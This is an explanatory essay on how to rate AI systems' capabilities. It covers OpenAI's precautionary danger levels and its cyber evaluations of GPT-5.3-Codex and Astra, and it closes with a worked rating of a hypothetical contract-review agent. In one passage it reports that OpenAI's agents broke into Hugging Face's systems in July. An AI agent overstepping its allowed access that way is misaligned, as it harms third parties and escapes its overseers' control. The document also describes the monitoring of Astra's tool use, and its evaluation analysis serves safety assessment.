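If a system has all the abilities a job requires but doesn't use them successfully often enough, the gap between demonstration and usefulness is one of degree, and improving those abilities should close it. The gap is one of kind if the job requires an ability that the system lacks and the demonstration never tested. For example, an agent might find 95% of the unusual clauses in a contract but never notice that an annex is missing, and raising the 95% to 99% wouldn't help it notice.

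Some of the evidence suggests a gap of degree, such as the rise in the best Remote Labor Index score from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months. Models and harnesses improved over that period, but the kind of project stayed the same. Other evidence suggests a gap of kind, because agents working on unpublished research questions did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. Morris and colleagues expect something like this when they list abilities such as knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for a general system. Many benchmarks give the system everything it needs, so they don't test whether it would ask for help.

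A gap of degree can contain several problems of different kinds. Driverless cars seemed to need only a lower failure rate, but each tenfold cut tended to require different work. A rater can look for such problems by scoring the parts of a job separately and repeating the test as models improve. If all the parts improve together, she has little reason to suspect a missing ability. If one part stays near zero while the others approach 100%, she should list it as an ability the system hasn't shown, because an average would hide it.

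### Levels based on what testers cannot rule out

A buyer usually credits a system only with what it has shown, but OpenAI may assign a model a dangerous-capability level when it can't rule out that the model has reached it. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during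 development as well.

A simple calculation explains why a company might act on a possibility. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the ability and *r* the chance that, without safeguards, the ability would lead to a disaster. Let *s* be the share of such disasters that safeguards would prevent, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth their cost if

*q* > *C* / (*r* × *s* × *D*)

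With invented figures of $500 million for *C*, 5% for *r*, 50% for *s* and $200 billion for *D*, the bar is 10%, so the company should pay for the safeguards even if it is 85% sure that the model lacks the ability. But if *r* is 0.5%, the bar rises to 100%, and the safeguards would only break even if the ability were certain. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows how to measure well.

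OpenAI also tends towards caution in its testing. It uses the best harness available, the strongest settings and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what others might achieve. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions. If the test had 100 questions and the model got 49 of the other 70 right, its raw score would be 49% and its success rate when it tried would be 70%, but counting refusals as successes would raise its score to 79%.

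For the February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. It chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Whole campaigns against messy real systems |
| Carrying out an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, an emulated network | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |
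| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | Flaws outside web applications |

On the capture-the-flag exercises, one success in 12 attempts is enough, because an attacker can discard the failures. OpenAI instead averages single attempts on CVE-Bench, because inconsistent attackers find it harder to operate on a large scale and avoid detection, so reliability is part of this danger rating.

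OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, so OpenAI ruled out High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so the tests could not rule out High. The two models scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, so a model can apparently move up a level without being much better. Ruling out High also depends on good elicitation.

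OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that it had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

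According to OpenAI, the August precaution was right about Astra, and it came 25 days before the firm finding. This is only one case, and OpenAI made both judgements. The exploit results also apply to Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, and the default product is more restricted. An ordinary customer can therefore learn very little from the "Critical" rating about what she will be able to do with the model, even though it describes what the model can do.

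### What it costs to rate too high

If a precautionary level turns out to be unnecessary, the company has spent resources on safeguards against an ability the model didn't have. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, with many Astra workloads still on hold in mid-August. Not all of this was due to the rating, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training followed that incident.

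Astra's restrictions also burden users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that ChatGPT and Codex users may get the chance to review the action, but a task run through OpenAI's API will stop. Most defenders have to wait for the advanced features that would help them find flaws before attackers do. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

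Precautionary levels can also become less informative. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections, although it hadn't determined that the model required them. Its rules let it "err on the side of caution" in this way. When Anthropic later revised those rules, it wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Testing couldn't settle whether some models had crossed them, and this uncertainty left the company with a weak case for persuading the rest of the industry to act.

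A precautionary level can justify restricting a model even if it is poor evidence that the model can do what the level describes. A rater can distinguish precautionary levels from demonstrated ones by stating the basis next to the level. GPT-5.3-Codex would be rated "High, not ruled out", and Astra would be rated "Critical, demonstrated in the developer's tests".

### A complete rating of a contract-review agent

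A hypothetical law firm wants to rate an agent that reviews supply contracts. It draws 100 contracts at random from last year's files and counts a review as a success if a senior lawyer would send it to the client without important corrections. It defines the system as the product as sold, including its harness, and the users as its own lawyers.

The agent succeeds on 90 contracts when it has a specially tuned harness, eight attempts at each contract and a second model that picks the best attempt. The product as sold makes one attempt and succeeds on 70. A lawyer needs 60 minutes to review a contract by hand and 30 to check the agent's review. Last quarter the firm handled 2,000 such contracts, of which 1,880 came from clients who forbid AI. The lawyers used the agent for 100 of the other 120.

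| Quantity | Entry | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Best elicited performance | 90%, with a tuned harness and eight attempts | 83% to 94%, and more effort might raise it |
| Success on a single attempt | 70%, with the product as sold | 60% to 78%, with no repeated runs |
| Usefulness | 12 minutes saved on a 60-minute contract | 6 to 17 minutes, if lawyers catch every error |
| Adoption | 5% of all contracts, 83% where clients allow it | Clients who allow AI may send easier contracts |

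To assign a level, the firm needs to compare the agent with people. Suppose lawyers with their usual software review the same 100 contracts. Half of the lawyers succeed on at least 80, and the top tenth on at least 93. Staff with no legal training succeed on 45. On the Levels of AGI scale, the agent's best elicited performance is Competent, and the product as sold is only Emerging.

The firm then reads all 30 failed reviews from the single-attempt test and applies the amended rule to each cause.

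| What went wrong | Contracts | Does it lower the product's level? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or misread a clause | 14 | Yes |
| Didn't notice that an annex was missing | 8 | Yes, because a lawyer would have asked for it |
| Couldn't open a scanned file | 5 | Yes, though it wouldn't lower the level of the model alone |
| Refused a contract for weapons parts | 3 | No, because it made no attempt |

Excluding refusals, the agent succeeded in 70 of 97 attempts, or 72%. Even if it had succeeded on all five scanned contracts, it would have reached only 77%, still below the median lawyer, so the product stays at Emerging either way. The eight missing annexes should be listed separately in the rating, because the agent may be entirely unable to notice that something is missing.

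The clients' ban doesn't lower the level, but the firm should still find out why they forbid AI. Some may worry about confidential papers leaving the building, and might accept a version that runs on the firm's own computers. That would change the product but not how well the agent reviews contracts. Other clients may have heard that it misses clauses. The 70% already accounts for those errors, so lowering the level again because of the ban would count them twice.

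| Purpose | Figures used | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse, such as searching thousands of suppliers' contracts for weaknesses to exploit | 90%, as a lower bound | Competent demonstrated, Expert not ruled out |
| Deciding whether to buy | 70% success, 48 minutes on average | Worth using where clients allow it, if a lawyer checks every review |
| Forecasting the firm's staffing | 5% adoption, 12 minutes saved | 20 hours saved per quarter, out of 2,000 |

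"Expert not ruled out" appears in the first row because the uncertainty around the 90% extends to 94%, and the top tenth of lawyers score 93% or higher. A buyer has no reason to assume the agent is at Expert level just because it might be.

The staffing forecast could change a great deal even if the agent stayed the same. If every client lifted its ban and the lawyers used the agent for 83% of all contracts, it would save about 330 hours a quarter, or 17% of the time the firm spends on this work, compared with 1% now. A forecaster should give both percentages and estimate how soon clients will lift their bans.

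The purchase rating is the easiest to overturn. If lawyers miss one failed review in five and each miss adds five hours of work later, using the agent takes more time than it saves. The firm should put some contracts with known mistakes into the checking queue and count how many its lawyers catch. It should also run the same contracts several times to learn which kinds the agent handles reliably.

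A new model or harness should lead to a complete new rating. OpenAI likewise reassesses a model when it lets customers fine-tune it, releases it for download, adds significant features or finds an unexpectedly large gain from a minor update. The law firm also needs new tests for a new language or type of contract, because the 100 contracts don't cover it. If somebody publishes a better way to prompt such agents, the firm needs to repeat only the test of best elicited performance. A price change affects only the decision to buy. If lawyers start rejecting more than 40% of the agent's reviews, the single-attempt figure is probably out of date, whatever the cause.

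If a large client lifts its ban, the firm should update the adoption entry and initially leave the level unchanged. But that client's contracts may be longer or more unusual than those the agent has been getting, so the firm should test a sample of them before it relies on the 70% figure.
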